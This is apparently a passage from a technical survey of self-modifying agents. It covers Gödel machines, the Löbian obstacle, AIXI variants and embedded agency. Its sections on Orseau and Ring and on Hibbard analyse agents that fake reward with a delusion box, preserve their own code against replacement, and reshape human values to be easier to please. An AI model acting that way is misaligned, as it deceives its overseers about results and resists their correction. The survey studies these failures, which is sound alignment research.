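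Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of total rewards over an unlimited future belongs to this class if the agent discounts later rewards and can compute the discounted rewards exactly. The agent adds up the candidate's rewards to some step and assumes the highest possible reward after that. If at any step this total is lower than what the fallback has earned by then, the candidate is worse.

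With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards after step 50 can add only about 0.05 to the total. If a candidate is worse than the fallback by 0.2 in total, the first 50 steps are enough to show this. Even with the extra 0.05, the candidate's sum over those steps will be at least 0.09 below what the fallback has earned by then. This lets the agent trust a successor's proof that the successor's next action is good without knowing what that action will be. Fallenstein and Soares still call their solutions partial and regard the problem as open.

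### Putting off a task forever

Too much trust is also dangerous. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice again with the same program.

In the procrastination paradox, the agent might argue that it can safely wait to press the button. At the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed even if it waits again. If its proofs are always right, the button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent doesn't need to press it now. But the same argument applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

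An agent that uses ordinary set theory avoids the paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. It can't prove that its later proofs will be right, so it can't justify waiting and falls back on pressing the button. Any method of removing the obstacle therefore has to avoid bringing the paradox back. Fallenstein and Soares report that a proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities in place of proofs, runs into almost the same problem. The endless sequence of theories seems to avoid it, because the class of statements the agent can trust excludes "someone will eventually press the button", which no amount of waiting can disprove.

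The paradox applies to a variant of the Gödel machine that Schmidhuber also allows, in which the target theorem has "≥" in place of ">". This variant rewrites itself once it can prove that the change does no harm. Suppose pressing the button is worth 1 and the problem solver is about to press it. The original machine will never install a program that waits, because no program can be worth more than 1. The variant needs to prove only that the new program is worth at least as much, and a program that waits and presses later would also be worth 1.

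In a consistent theory, the obstacle still prevents the relaxed machine from using the circular argument. The machine would be at risk only if its designers made it trust its own proofs more. Even then, the argument would fail if waiting reduced the reward. Schmidhuber's reward axioms can deduct reward for every instruction, and if the deduction for one step of waiting is 0.001, a program that waits is worth at most 0.999.

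A machine that trusts its own proofs can wait forever even with the strict inequality. In the earlier example, the reward grows at every step and the agent can collect it only once. At step three, when the reward is 3/4, such a machine could reason that its successor will either collect 4/5 at the next step or have a proof that waiting is worth even more. Both are strictly better than 3/4, so it waits, and by the same reasoning it waits at every later step. A strict gain is always available because this environment has no best time to collect. If the machine knows when its life will end, the reasoning no longer applies at the last step, so it collects the reward then.

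### The same test in a program that simulates itself

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) take a different approach to the Gödel machine in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They use Kleene's recursion theorem to construct a program that reads its own source code and simulates itself for a limited number of steps. An evaluator then judges the record of the simulation, and a modifier writes the next program to run. The evaluator can use any standard, as long as the evaluation always finishes.

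To match the Gödel machine, they replace both components. The new evaluator accepts a rewrite only if the simulation contains a valid proof of a target theorem whose deadline has not passed. The new modifier searches for such proofs and makes the rewrite, or leaves the program unchanged if it finds none. They prove that this program makes the same rewrites in the same order as a Gödel machine with the same axioms and utility function. It also behaves identically between rewrites, so Theorem 4.1 applies to it too.

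The equivalence is not very surprising, since the new components perform the same functions as the machine's own *check* and proof searcher. But it shows that the guarantee comes from the evaluator, not from the program's ability to read and change itself. If the evaluator used test scores, the program could still rewrite every part of itself, but Theorem 4.1 would no longer apply.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that no safety rule in the program's own code is secure, because some sequence of rewrites can change any part of the code, including the evaluator. They conclude that only a boundary outside the program can guarantee such a rule. But their proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that runs through all possible texts. By their own definition, a program's current evaluator and modifier determine its next version, so a program whose modifier always returns the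 code unchanged will never reach another version, regardless of the theorem. The result shows that a Gödel machine could write code without the safety rule, but not that it would ever prove the removal useful.

The connection to language models is looser. A Gödel machine requires complete access to its own workings, and Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current models have this. They also note that practical systems named after the Gödel machine have replaced its proofs with statistical tests.

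On their account, a program can avoid the limits set by Löb's theorem by simulating a model of itself, without trying to prove that all its own reasoning is correct. This may be true of the general construction, but the version with the proof-based evaluator makes exactly the same rewrites as a Gödel machine, so it must also miss every improvement that the Löbian obstacle prevents a Gödel machine from proving.

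## AIXI, AIXItl and agents that are part of their world

The Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is useful before it makes one. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, needs no such proof because it cannot rewrite itself. It plans the best response to everything that could happen for the rest of its life, then takes the first action of that plan.

### Reading AIXI's equation

If AIXI's lifetime ends at step *m*, its action at step *t* is

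argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} ( r_t + … + r_m ) · ξ(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m)

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last term, ξ, is the weight AIXI gives to a sequence of percepts if it takes a given sequence of actions:

ξ(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m) = Σ_q 2^(−length of q)

The sum covers every program *q* that outputs those percepts when it receives those actions. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment, and shorter programs get more weight. Suppose that only two programs fit what the delivery robot has seen so far. One is 10 bits long and describes a working charger, and the other is 12 bits long and describes a dead one. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI in the robot's place would be 80% confident that the charger works. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that don't match its percepts, so if only the 12-bit program would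 have output the next percept, the 10-bit program drops out of the sum.

The bracket adds up the rewards from now to the last step. To its left, each Σ averages over the percepts that might arrive, and each max picks the best action given the percepts so far. In the two-step robot example, without discounting, the inner max picks a delivery at step two, which succeeds with probability 0.9 after charging and 0.25 otherwise. Charging first is worth 0.9 and delivering first is worth 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65, so AIXI charges first.

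Every max in the chain uses the same rewards and the same ξ, so AIXI assumes that its later self will choose by its present criterion. This assumption is correct by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem on consistent weights, since *m* is a fixed date. The equation therefore includes uniform policy evaluation, but in a very limited form, because AIXI ranks only world actions. The equation does not represent successors or methods of deliberation, and it treats AIXI's thinking as taking no time.

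AIXI is also not among its own hypotheses, because every *q* is a computable program and AIXI is not computable. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to simulate the player. Events in the environment cannot overwrite AIXI's policy, so AIXI never has to consider what should replace it.

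### AIXItl and its fixed routine

No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter also defined AIXItl, which a computer could run in principle. It competes with all programs of at most *l* bits that use at most *t* steps per action. At each step, every such program outputs an action and a number, which is its claim about how much reward it will earn from then on. An outer routine chooses among them:

1. Before acting at all, it goes through every possible proof up to a maximum length. It keeps each program for which it finds a proof that the claims never exceed the program's true expected reward, as measured by ξ.
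2. It discards programs longer than *l* bits.
3. At each step, it runs every remaining program for up to *t* steps. A program that does not finish gets a claim of zero.
4. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim, receives the next percept and goes back to the previous instruction.

Without the proofs, a program could be chosen every time by outputting the highest possible estimate of its own future reward. Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the limits, when they are compared by reward estimates that are proven not to be too high.

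The routine is a meta-level evaluator because it evaluates programs, which in turn choose the actions. It is still within the agent's objective, since a claim is a guaranteed minimum for the same expected reward that AIXI maximises. But the claim can be lower than the expected reward, so the routine may run a worse program. If one program has an expected reward of 10 but a provable claim of only 6, and another has an expected reward and a provable claim of 7, the routine runs the second.

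The routine can also abandon a good plan halfway. Suppose that at step one program A correctly claims 10 for a plan that yields its reward only at step two. At step two A claims 0, which is valid because it is not too high. The routine then switches to program B, which correctly claims 1, so AIXItl gets 1 instead of the 10 that A alone would have got. A version of A with an accurate claim at step two would prevent this, if it fits within *l* and *t* and has a short enough proof. Larger limits therefore make the problem less likely.

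AIXItl never compares its own routine with alternatives. The Gödel machine can replace its own proof searcher, but AIXItl must keep its limits, its proof search and its rule of running every program at every step, so it lacks full scope.

This matters because the routine is extremely slow. With programs of up to l bits and t steps each, every action takes on the order of t · 2^l steps, which is about a trillion when l is 20 and t is a million. The initial search through proofs of up to P bits takes on the order of P² · 2^P steps. At P = 100 this is roughly 10^34 steps, or about 400 million years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second.

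AIXItl does its initial search only once, so the search time per action approaches zero over a long enough life and does not appear in an asymptotic bound on the time per action. Schmidhuber objects that the search time still matters under a utility function that counts time. Under such a function AIXItl is usually a terrible choice, although it is an excellent one when time is ignored. For example, a Gödel machine with a lifetime of a century would value AIXItl at zero, because AIXItl would still be searching for proofs when the century ended.

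*Failures of an embodied AIXI* points out a further problem with building AIXItl into a machine. The obvious design connects its output directly to its motors, which leaves it unable to modify itself. It will then miss out on any trade in which the other party first requires it to change its code so that it must keep its side of the bargain.

### Letting the environment read and write the program

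In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let an agent modeled on AIXI modify its own code, in an environment that can read the code but not change it. They used this model to study a test they called the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, an agent can get more reward than it otherwise could, but only by making itself unable to take any action except a default one.

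An agent with one standard should accept a genuine offer, because it values its intelligence only as a means to reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10. If the agent could earn only 0.5 per step on its own, keeping its intelligence is worth 5. An agent that wrongly trusts the offer cannot recover. If it would be left with nothing, it should accept whenever the offer is more than 50% likely to be genuine.

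In a companion paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment write to the agent's code. The agent proposes its next program and the environment returns the program that will actually run, which may be different. A machine outside the environment executes the code instantly, whatever it contains. The agent's initial code values an action by adding up

ρ(o | ha) · [ w · u(hao) + v(hao, c(hao)) ]

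over every observation *o* that could follow. Here *w* is the weight of that time step, *c* is the program that the environment returns, and c(hao) is the action this program will take. This is a realistic value function, so the definition assumes uniform evaluation over actions and successors. Deliberation takes no resources, so there is nothing to rank there.

Ring and Orseau then added a delusion box, a device that lets the agent rewrite its own observations before they arrive. They compared four agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight time:

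| Agent | Source of utility | With a delusion box | If the environment can also rewrite its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward in its observations | Uses it | Acts to preserve its code |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal | Uses it | Resembles a survival agent, but must give up some information |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Uses it | Resembles a survival agent, but must give up some information |
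| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Does not use it consistently | Behaves as designed, with more caution |

The reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to report a reward of 1. If honest work earns an average reward of *r*, the agent will do this once its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not earlier. For r = 0.5, that threshold is 67%. The goal-seeking agent needs far less confidence if the box offers a shortcut, because its weights halve with each step of delay. If it can fake success with 3 observations and real success would take 10 actions, a confidence of 1/128 is enough. The prediction-seeking agent makes the box produce easily predictable output. Such output would be useless to the knowledge-seeking agent because it contains no information about the world behind the box.

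Three of the four agents defeat their designers' purpose even though each ranks everything by a single standard. That standard is defined in terms of observations, which the box lets the agent produce directly. Ring and Orseau remark that the Gödel machine would not avoid this either, since the box actually increases the quantity that its target theorem compares.

The result on survival follows from the box, because once the reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, only a change to its code can lower that reward. Ring and Orseau consider a case in which the environment can replace the agent only with a simpleton, which always sets the box to report 0. The reward is then 1 exactly when the original code is still running, so the agent has the same utility function as one built only to survive.

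Such an agent may also stop learning. In one of Ring and Orseau's environments, choosing action 0 deletes the agent's program for a step and then restores it. Once the agent has enough evidence that it might be in this environment, it never tries action 0 again, so it would not discover if the danger later went away. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as arguments rather than theorems. The equivalence with survival concerns an optimal agent that already knows its environment, but they expect learning agents to behave similarly in the long run.

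### When only the designers choose

A year later, the same two researchers removed the external machine. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, define an agent that the environment itself computes, so that the agent can have no more time or memory than its world provides. They write π_t for the agent's complete contents at step *t*, including its program and its memory, and give its value as

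V(π_1…π_{t−1}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_1…π_{t−1}) · [ γ_t · u(π_1…π_t) + V(π_1…π_t) ]

where γ_t is the weight of step *t*. The best agent is the initial program π_1, of at most *l* bits, with the highest value. Without the limit on length, the best program might be infinitely long.

Orseau and Ring's equation has no max, whereas AIXI's has one at every step. After step one, everything the agent does results from the environment running its code, and ρ predicts it like any other physical process. They conclude that only whoever writes the initial program makes a genuine choice.

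The utility function belongs to the designers too. It determines which program is best, but Orseau and Ring note that the program need not represent it. In one of their examples, the world is a grid of cells that change by simple rules, as in the Game of Life, and the agent is a square patch of cells. Its utility is 1 as long as a pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. The best patch is the one whose heart lasts longest, even if nothing in the patch computes how long it will last.

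This model therefore drops uniform evaluation as an assumption about the agent. The designers apply one functional once, to pick a program, and that program may rank its own successors in any way. Suppose one program for the delivery robot carefully compares successors by expected deliveries, but spends so much energy on this that it makes only 70 deliveries. Another lets a workshop install the shortest successor and makes 80. Designers who count deliveries should install the second program, even though deliveries play no part in how its successor is chosen. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes agents of this general kind as made of parts that can work at cross purposes.

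The approach also avoids the regress that arises when an agent has to account for the effects of its own calculations. The designers' formula scores each program by what happens when it runs, including the time it spends reasoning about itself, much as Russell and Subramanian compared whole programs by their results. However, the approach still requires someone to evaluate the formula, which no physical designer can do.

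An embedded agent could predict, for example, that its owners will give it new sensors or faster code. Orseau and Ring argue that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine cannot make such predictions even in principle, though a Gödel machine could accept new code from outsiders who supplied a proof.

However, once the environment contains the agent's code, the rewards it gives can depend on that code. For every reinforcement-learning agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run. Wyeth and Hutter think the 2012 model captures every problem of being part of the world, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

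### Learning what one's own improvements are worth

A self-improving agent often cannot calculate the benefit of more computing power, because the calculation would require that power. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, proposes that the agent learn the benefit from experience. In chess, for example, playing strength rises regularly with search depth, so one can predict how well a program would play at a greater depth without running the deeper search.

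At each step *t*, Hibbard's agent looks back and assigns a value to every earlier step *i*, using the utilities that actually followed:

value of step *i* = ( Σ_{j=i}^{t} γ^(j−i) · u_j ) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

The denominator corrects for the short record. With γ = 0.9 and a utility of 0.5 on each of the last three steps, the sum is 1.355 and the value is 5, the same as the discounted sum of a utility of 0.5 that continued forever. The agent adds these values to its record as if they were observations. It then finds the single program that best explains the whole record, with a preference for short programs, and uses it to predict the value that would follow each possible next action. It takes the action with the highest predicted value.

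The agent looks only one action ahead and assumes nothing about what it will be like afterwards. If past increases in memory led to higher utility, its model can learn this, and it can also learn from improvements observed in other agents. The agent recalculates the whole record with its current utility function, so it judges its past rewrites by what it cares about now. This is close to the realistic value function, except that the forecast comes from statistics. The weakness is that, for a kind of rewrite that neither the agent nor any agent it has observed has made, the forecast depends entirely on how well the model generalises.

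Uniform evaluation is again an assumption here, since the agent ranks ordinary actions and self-improvements by the same predicted value. But Hibbard also describes a case in which part of the design is not subject to this ranking. At each step the agent judges everything by one fixed set of human values, but its definition periodically updates those values to the ones people then hold. Hibbard warns that the agent may modify its definition to remove the updates, like the realistic agent that would rather stop learning what people value.

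If the agent instead judges each action by the values people held just before it, the model can learn how human values change. The agent then has a reason to make people easier to please. Hibbard proposes giving a value of zero to any action that raises people's opinion of the same events by changing the people. Suppose that after an action, people's ratings of an unchanged history differ from their earlier rating by −1, +2 and −2. His strictest rule would give the action zero because one difference is positive. A looser rule adds the differences and lets the action keep its value because the sum is −1. Either rule is part of the standard that ranks actions, so the agent has less reason to remove it. Hibbard doubts that anyone could prove that the learned model will always follow the rule, and suggests estimating the probability that it won't.

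### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI plans its later actions, and an agent can predict them instead. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined such an agent in 2023 and named it Self-AIXI. It has AIXI's mixture ξ of possible environments and a second mixture, ζ, of policies that it might itself be following. Each time it acts, it gives more weight to the policies that predicted the action. To choose its next action, it calculates

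argmax_a Q(ζ, ξ, a)

which is the action with the highest expected reward if the environment behaves as ξ predicts and the agent itself then behaves as ζ predicts. The long chain of maxima has shrunk to a single one.

The agent's uncertainty about its own later actions can now change what it does. Suppose the delivery robot, with γ = 0.9, assigns probability *p* to delivering at step two and 1 − *p* to sitting idle. Charging first is worth 0.81*p* and delivering first is worth 0.4 + 0.225*p*, so charging is better only if *p* is above about 0.68. AIXI would assume that it will deliver.

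Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall relative to AIXI nevertheless approaches zero over time. Their proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those in ζ. By observing itself, the agent then comes to predict its own behaviour accurately. Because it always takes the action that looks best, it eventually reaches a point where almost nothing is left to gain from changing a single action. The last step is to show that such an agent is also close to the best whole plan. If a single change can gain less than β, the total loss is less than

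β / (1 − γ(1 + α))

With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, β = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this is about 0.18.

The number α comes from a condition that Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy". On average, the agent's shortfall after any action it might have taken must be at most 1 + α times its shortfall after the action it does take. At γ = 0.9, α must be below about 0.11. They conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in some exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the condition practically assumes the conclusion. His swimmer, who would rather stay ashore than risk drowning, shows how it can fail. With the earlier payoffs of 1 for reaching the island and −10 for drowning, staying ashore has a shortfall of 1. A swimmer who sees a 20% chance of drowning expects 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 in the water, a shortfall of 2.2. That is 2.2 times the shortfall on shore, while the condition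 allows at most about 1.11 times at γ = 0.9.

Self-AIXI is the first of these agents for which uniform evaluation over time is a derived result. It does not assume that its later choices will follow its present criterion, but if the theorem's conditions hold, it eventually performs as well as an agent that makes this assumption. In experiments with simplified versions of Self-AIXI and AIXI, Self-AIXI did better in three environments and equally well in two.

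### Actions as evidence

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent they call joint AIXI, which uses a single universal distribution to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so its own actions become evidence about its environment. Suppose it considers two worlds equally likely, and agents like it press a button 80% of the time in one and 20% of the time in the other. Pressing the button raises its confidence in the first world from 50% to 80%.

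Joint AIXI forecasts differently from AIXI but still plans by maximising at every later step, so it also assumes uniform evaluation. Its forecast can fail even in a simple environment where the reward always equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, the joint distribution never reliably assigns high probability to this rule. AIXI's ordinary mixture learns the rule because it takes actions as given and predicts only the percepts. The joint distribution must also predict the actions, and an uncomputable agent's actions may follow no pattern that the distribution can represent.

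This is a worst case, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence. The universal distribution loses some probability to programs that stop producing output, so its predictions for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in deterministic environments, rescaling these predictions to add up to 1 (so that 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25) is enough to guarantee that the agent eventually predicts each percept correctly, whatever actions it takes.

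A more thorough solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a program's probability of giving a certain output is above or below a threshold, even if the program consults the same device. It avoids contradictions by answering at random when the probability equals the threshold. An AIXI-like agent with such an oracle is no more complex than the environments it considers, so it can include itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter regard this approach as excellent but seriously limited, because the agent still has unlimited computing power and it is therefore unclear how it would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

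*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to worlds with several agents. Its embedded Bayesian agents have beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself. Because an agent favors universes that short programs can describe, it expects other agents to resemble it. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing a universe with two copies of it takes little more, while describing a universe with two unrelated agents takes about 2,000.

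The resemblance affects what the agents choose. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent will defect, because defecting gives it more whatever the other does. An agent that expects the other to make the same choice with probability *s* values cooperation at 3*s* and defection at *s* + 5(1 − *s*), so it cooperates if *s* is above about 71%. These two kinds of agent can each apply a single standard to all their choices and still act in opposite ways, because they forecast the other's choice differently.

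Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe is among their agents' hypotheses, the agents' forecasts of what actually happens become accurate, and the agents come close to an equilibrium in which each one's policy is the best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself. Uniform evaluation at each moment is part of the agents' design. But an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes may remain untested, so the best policy according to its beliefs may not be the best one available.

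### How much self-trust is enough

Wyeth argues that an agent benefits from predicting its later actions, despite the self-doubt this causes. He considers a robot that cleans up nuclear sites, in rooms where radiation can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. Suppose that cleaning a room is worth 1, and the robot has a 30% chance of malfunctioning there and doing damage worth −5. An AIXI-like robot plans to behave properly once inside, values the room at 1, and goes back in after every accident. A robot that predicts its own behaviour learns to value the room at 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8 and stays out.

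The robot stays out of the room and the swimmer stays on shore because neither assumes that its later self will carry out the plan. This doubt is justified only for the robot, so an agent that assumes uniform evaluation over time will judge the swimmer's case correctly but not the robot's.

Wyeth combines one-step planning with a reflective oracle and a joint distribution over actions and percepts to get both right. One-step planning gives an optimal policy if the agent's beliefs exactly match the true environment and its own policy, including what it would do after actions it never takes. This is because the agent picks the best action at each point given what it will do later, and it knows that its later actions will also be the best by its present criterion.

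The theorem that Wyeth has since marked as broken was meant to extend this to an agent that trusts itself strongly but not completely. It stated that in a deterministic environment, for any tolerance ε, there is some δ such that an agent at least 1 − δ confident in the correct description of its world and itself loses at most ε.

Suppose the swimmer is 99% confident in the correct description, which is that it stays on shore but would swim if it were in the water. Nearly all of the remaining 1% goes to a description in which it jumps in and drowns. When the agent works out what to expect if it jumps, the correct description drops out because it gives jumping a probability of zero. What remains is almost entirely the description in which the agent drowns. The agent therefore stays on shore, as the correct description predicted, and loses the full value of the island. Raising its confidence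 to 99.99% would change nothing, because that confidence is about what the agent does, not what would happen if it did something else. Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen oracle might repair the proof, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

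## Why a separate evaluator changes the agent's structure

AIXI, Self-AIXI and the Gödel machine make different forecasts and can change different things, but each judges its options by a single objective. The delivery robot whose workshop installs the shortest program is under two standards. One could treat the workshop as part of the robot's surroundings, or as a change in the robot itself. The case for the second view has three premises:

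1. What selects an agent's policy is what makes it the agent it is.
2. Adding an evaluator with its own standard changes what selects the policy.
3. An agent that changes what makes it the agent it is has modified itself.

If all three premises hold, an agent that adds such an evaluator modifies itself. The change is structural because it alters only how decisions are divided between components, while the robot's utility function and the available programs stay the same. This argument is a reconstruction from definitions in the literature, and the papers that give those definitions do not make it. Each premise also needs some qualification.

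### Policies and what selects them

Everitt and colleagues define an agent by its policy, which counts against the first premise. Without a workshop, the robot's policy π determines both the world action and the successor's name. Adding a workshop limits π to the world action and leaves the name to a second function, σ. But π and σ together still give an action and a name for every history, so the pair is an ordinary policy. The robot delivers at step one and installs Idler, just as a robot without a workshop would if it made both choices itself. If an agent is nothing more than its policy, adding the workshop only replaces one policy with another.

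The two robots behave differently when circumstances change. If programmers shorten Courier until it is shorter than Idler, the workshop will install Courier. A robot that foresees this will charge first, while a robot with a fixed policy of delivering and naming Idler will still do both. Predicting this difference requires knowing what selects the policy.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A robot that charges first because it has calculated the values of charging and delivering meets this definition. If charging no longer helped, so that a later delivery succeeded with probability 0.25, charging first would be worth 0.225 and delivering first 0.625, and the robot would deliver first. A robot with a hardwired rule to charge first would not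 switch.

The hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues compare also fit the first premise better than their general definition of an agent does, because each is a policy that maximises a particular value function. The premise is therefore reasonable for agents defined by what they maximise, including AIXI. It does not suit Orseau and Ring's embedded agents, which are the contents of a region of the world and need not maximise anything.

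The same test applies to evaluators. A workshop that always installs the shortest program is not an agent, because it would do so whatever the result. A workshop that minimises wheel wear is an agent, because it would switch from Idler to Courier if standing still began to damage the wheels more than driving. Kenton and colleagues warn that modellers often assume a causal model without much justification, and that modelling failures can lead to mistakes in safety analysis. A robot that modelled the wear-minimising workshop as a fixed rule would make this kind of mistake, because it would still expect Idler after the switch.

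### When an evaluator takes over a choice

The second premise doesn't hold for an evaluator that only gives advice. If an inspector reports how much each program wears down the wheels, the robot gains a percept but still chooses programs by how many parcels they deliver. It might install whatever the inspector recommends because those programs have delivered the most parcels so far, but it would stop following the recommendations once they led to fewer deliveries.

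A veto is an intermediate case. Suppose the workshop blocks every program longer than 1,000 lines. The robot still ranks successors by deliveries, but it has fewer to choose from. The model of Everitt and colleagues allows for this, since the set of names can be any set with at least one member. If the set has only one name, the agent cannot modify itself.

The premise holds only if the evaluator has the final say over some choice and would judge some possible option differently than the agent would. Past choices may not reveal this difference. A workshop that installs the fastest program makes the same choices as the robot would, as long as faster programs deliver more parcels. The two standards first conflict when someone writes a program that is fast because it drops parcels on the way.

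### Koch's four regimes

Koch offers a more precise way to classify the change. A system has rules that govern what it does, mechanisms that can change the rules, and criteria for selecting or judging those changes. When a neural network is in training, its weights act as rules, the optimiser is a mechanism and the loss function is a criterion. Koch defines four regimes by the deepest part that a change reaches:

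| Regime | What changes | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing in the organisation, though the system acts | It runs Courier for a whole shift |
| Local | A low-level rule, while the mechanism and criterion stay stable | It revises its estimate of how long a charge lasts |
| Structural | A control rule or a mechanism, while the criterion stays stable | It finds a new way to test successors, but still judges them by deliveries |
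| Evaluative | A criterion that served to select or judge changes | It begins to judge successors by wheel wear |

The regime depends on the period one considers. Pulling a hand away from a hot surface is a fixed response over a few seconds, but training over a longer period can alter it. The regime does not depend on whether the system understands what it is changing. Koch calls a change reflexive if the system's representation of that change helps bring it about, and blind otherwise. Either kind can occur at any depth.

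The same change in behaviour can come from different regimes, so Koch proposes testing systems on several tasks. A local change should alter what the system has learned but largely preserve how it learns, while a structural change should alter how it learns across the tasks. A similar test could look for a second evaluator by offering the robot pairs of successors that make the same number of deliveries but cause different amounts of wear. If the robot consistently ends up with the successor that causes less wear, something other than the number of deliveries is affecting the selection.

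A structural change alters how the system answers a question but leaves the question the same. Koch counts Gödel machines as an example, since they can rewrite the code that makes their modifications. In the evaluative regime, the question itself changes. Koch argues that the absence of any stable criterion cannot identify this regime, because every definite judgement, including the judgement that a criterion should change, needs some criterion to stay fixed while it is made. If the old criterion justifies its replacement, the revision still rests on the old criterion. If a different criterion justifies it, one has to explain where that criterion came from and how it relates to the old one. Koch calls this difficulty the evaluative lock.

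The robot that hands its choice of successor to a workshop could belong to either regime. Its utility function is intact and still ranks its world actions, and only the mechanism for choosing successors is new, which suggests the structural regime. But Koch identifies a criterion by its function. In one of Koch's examples, a patient in therapy gives up the belief that worrying is protective, and this change is structural unless the patient had used the belief to select other revisions. The robot's successors used to be selected by deliveries and are now selected by wheel wear, which suggests that its change is evaluative.

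On the reading closest to Koch's definitions, adding an evaluator with its own standard falls under the evaluative regime, even if nobody has edited a utility function, while adding one that applies the robot's own standard is only structural. If the robot makes the change itself, both are structural self-modifications in a broader sense, because they change which component makes which decisions.

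### Evaluators installed by designers

That proviso is the third premise. Koch counts a change as self-modification only if the system's own functioning produces it. If designers build the robot with a workshop from the start, nothing has been modified. If they add the workshop a year later, that isn't self-modification either, because the designers made the change.

The robot modifies itself only if its own action brings in the workshop. To do this in the model of Everitt and colleagues, the robot would have to name a successor that carries out the workshop's orders. A realistic agent would use its current utility function to judge that successor, as it would any other.

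Koch allows the robot and its designers to be treated as a single system, which modifies itself when the designers add a workshop, but points out that this changes the object under study and does not show any stronger kind of self-modification in the robot. The system's boundary must also stay the same across examples. Koch finds no uncontroversial case of the evaluative regime in current artificial systems, since their criteria generally come from outside or are subject to a further criterion that stays fixed.

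The original argument's conclusion is therefore narrower than it seems. Adding an evaluator that has its own standard and makes the final decision changes the agent's structure no matter who installs it, but the change is a self-modification only if the agent installs the evaluator itself.

### A separate program with the same goal

An evaluator can be a separate component and still use the same standard as the agent. In the online discussion *AI reflection problem*, one participant proposed a machine made of two programs. The object-level program O acts in the world, though at first it does nothing. The meta-level program M has a utility function and a prior (its initial belief about the world), and it searches through all possible proofs. When M proves that some program O′ has higher expected utility than O, it replaces O with O′ and continues searching. M stops if it proves that the current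 O is optimal, and it can never change itself.

M is a meta-level evaluator, but it is not outside the objective, because its utility function is the only one the machine is meant to serve. O need not represent that function and could follow any internal rule, as long as M can prove that following the rule leads to better results. M's evaluation does not cover the whole machine, however, since M never compares its own search method with another. In the Gödel machine, by contrast, the searcher is part of the code that the machine can rewrite.

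The obvious disadvantage is that M never gets faster. Suppose a searcher that can improve itself has 100 years. It spends the first 25 doubling its speed, the next 12.5 doubling it again, and so on. After ten doublings, about 50 years have passed and it runs 1,024 times as fast, so in the remaining time it can do about 51,000 years of search at the original speed, compared with M's total of 100 years.

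The proposal includes a reply to this. If M could modify itself, it might need a century to find the first modification worth making. It can instead spend that century finding an O that modifies itself, which would keep most of the speed-up. In the example, M would spend its first 25 years finding an O with its own searcher, and O would make the later doublings. The participant also expected M to find many easy improvements to O without running into Löb's theorem, and thought the combination of M and O much easier to reason about than a machine that can rewrite everything.

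This reply works for improvements whose effects M can prove directly, such as a version of O that gives the same outputs in half the time. It is weaker when O will rewrite itself based on its own proofs. To install such an O, M must prove that those rewrites will be beneficial, and M faces the Löbian obstacle again if O uses the same theory as M. M can avoid the obstacle by giving O a weaker theory, like the permanent certifier described earlier. But the obstacle also limits the rival machine, which would need similar proofs to justify many of its ten doublings. M's loss is therefore 51,000 years if all those proofs exist, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

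M might also have little to do once O has begun to improve itself. To replace O again, M would have to prove that the new program beats everything the current O will turn into, which is much harder than proving that it beats a program that does nothing.

A more serious problem is that the design assumes programs exist outside the world they act on. Its proposer admitted that O could accidentally destroy M's hardware, or O's own, with its mining claws. Another participant asked whether any solution would have to let M reason about itself and about the effects of being modified by O. The proposer agreed, and called this family of questions the most important one that nobody knew how to answer. If M is part of the world, M's condition affects the expected utility of each O, so M cannot rank programs properly without predicting what they will do to it.

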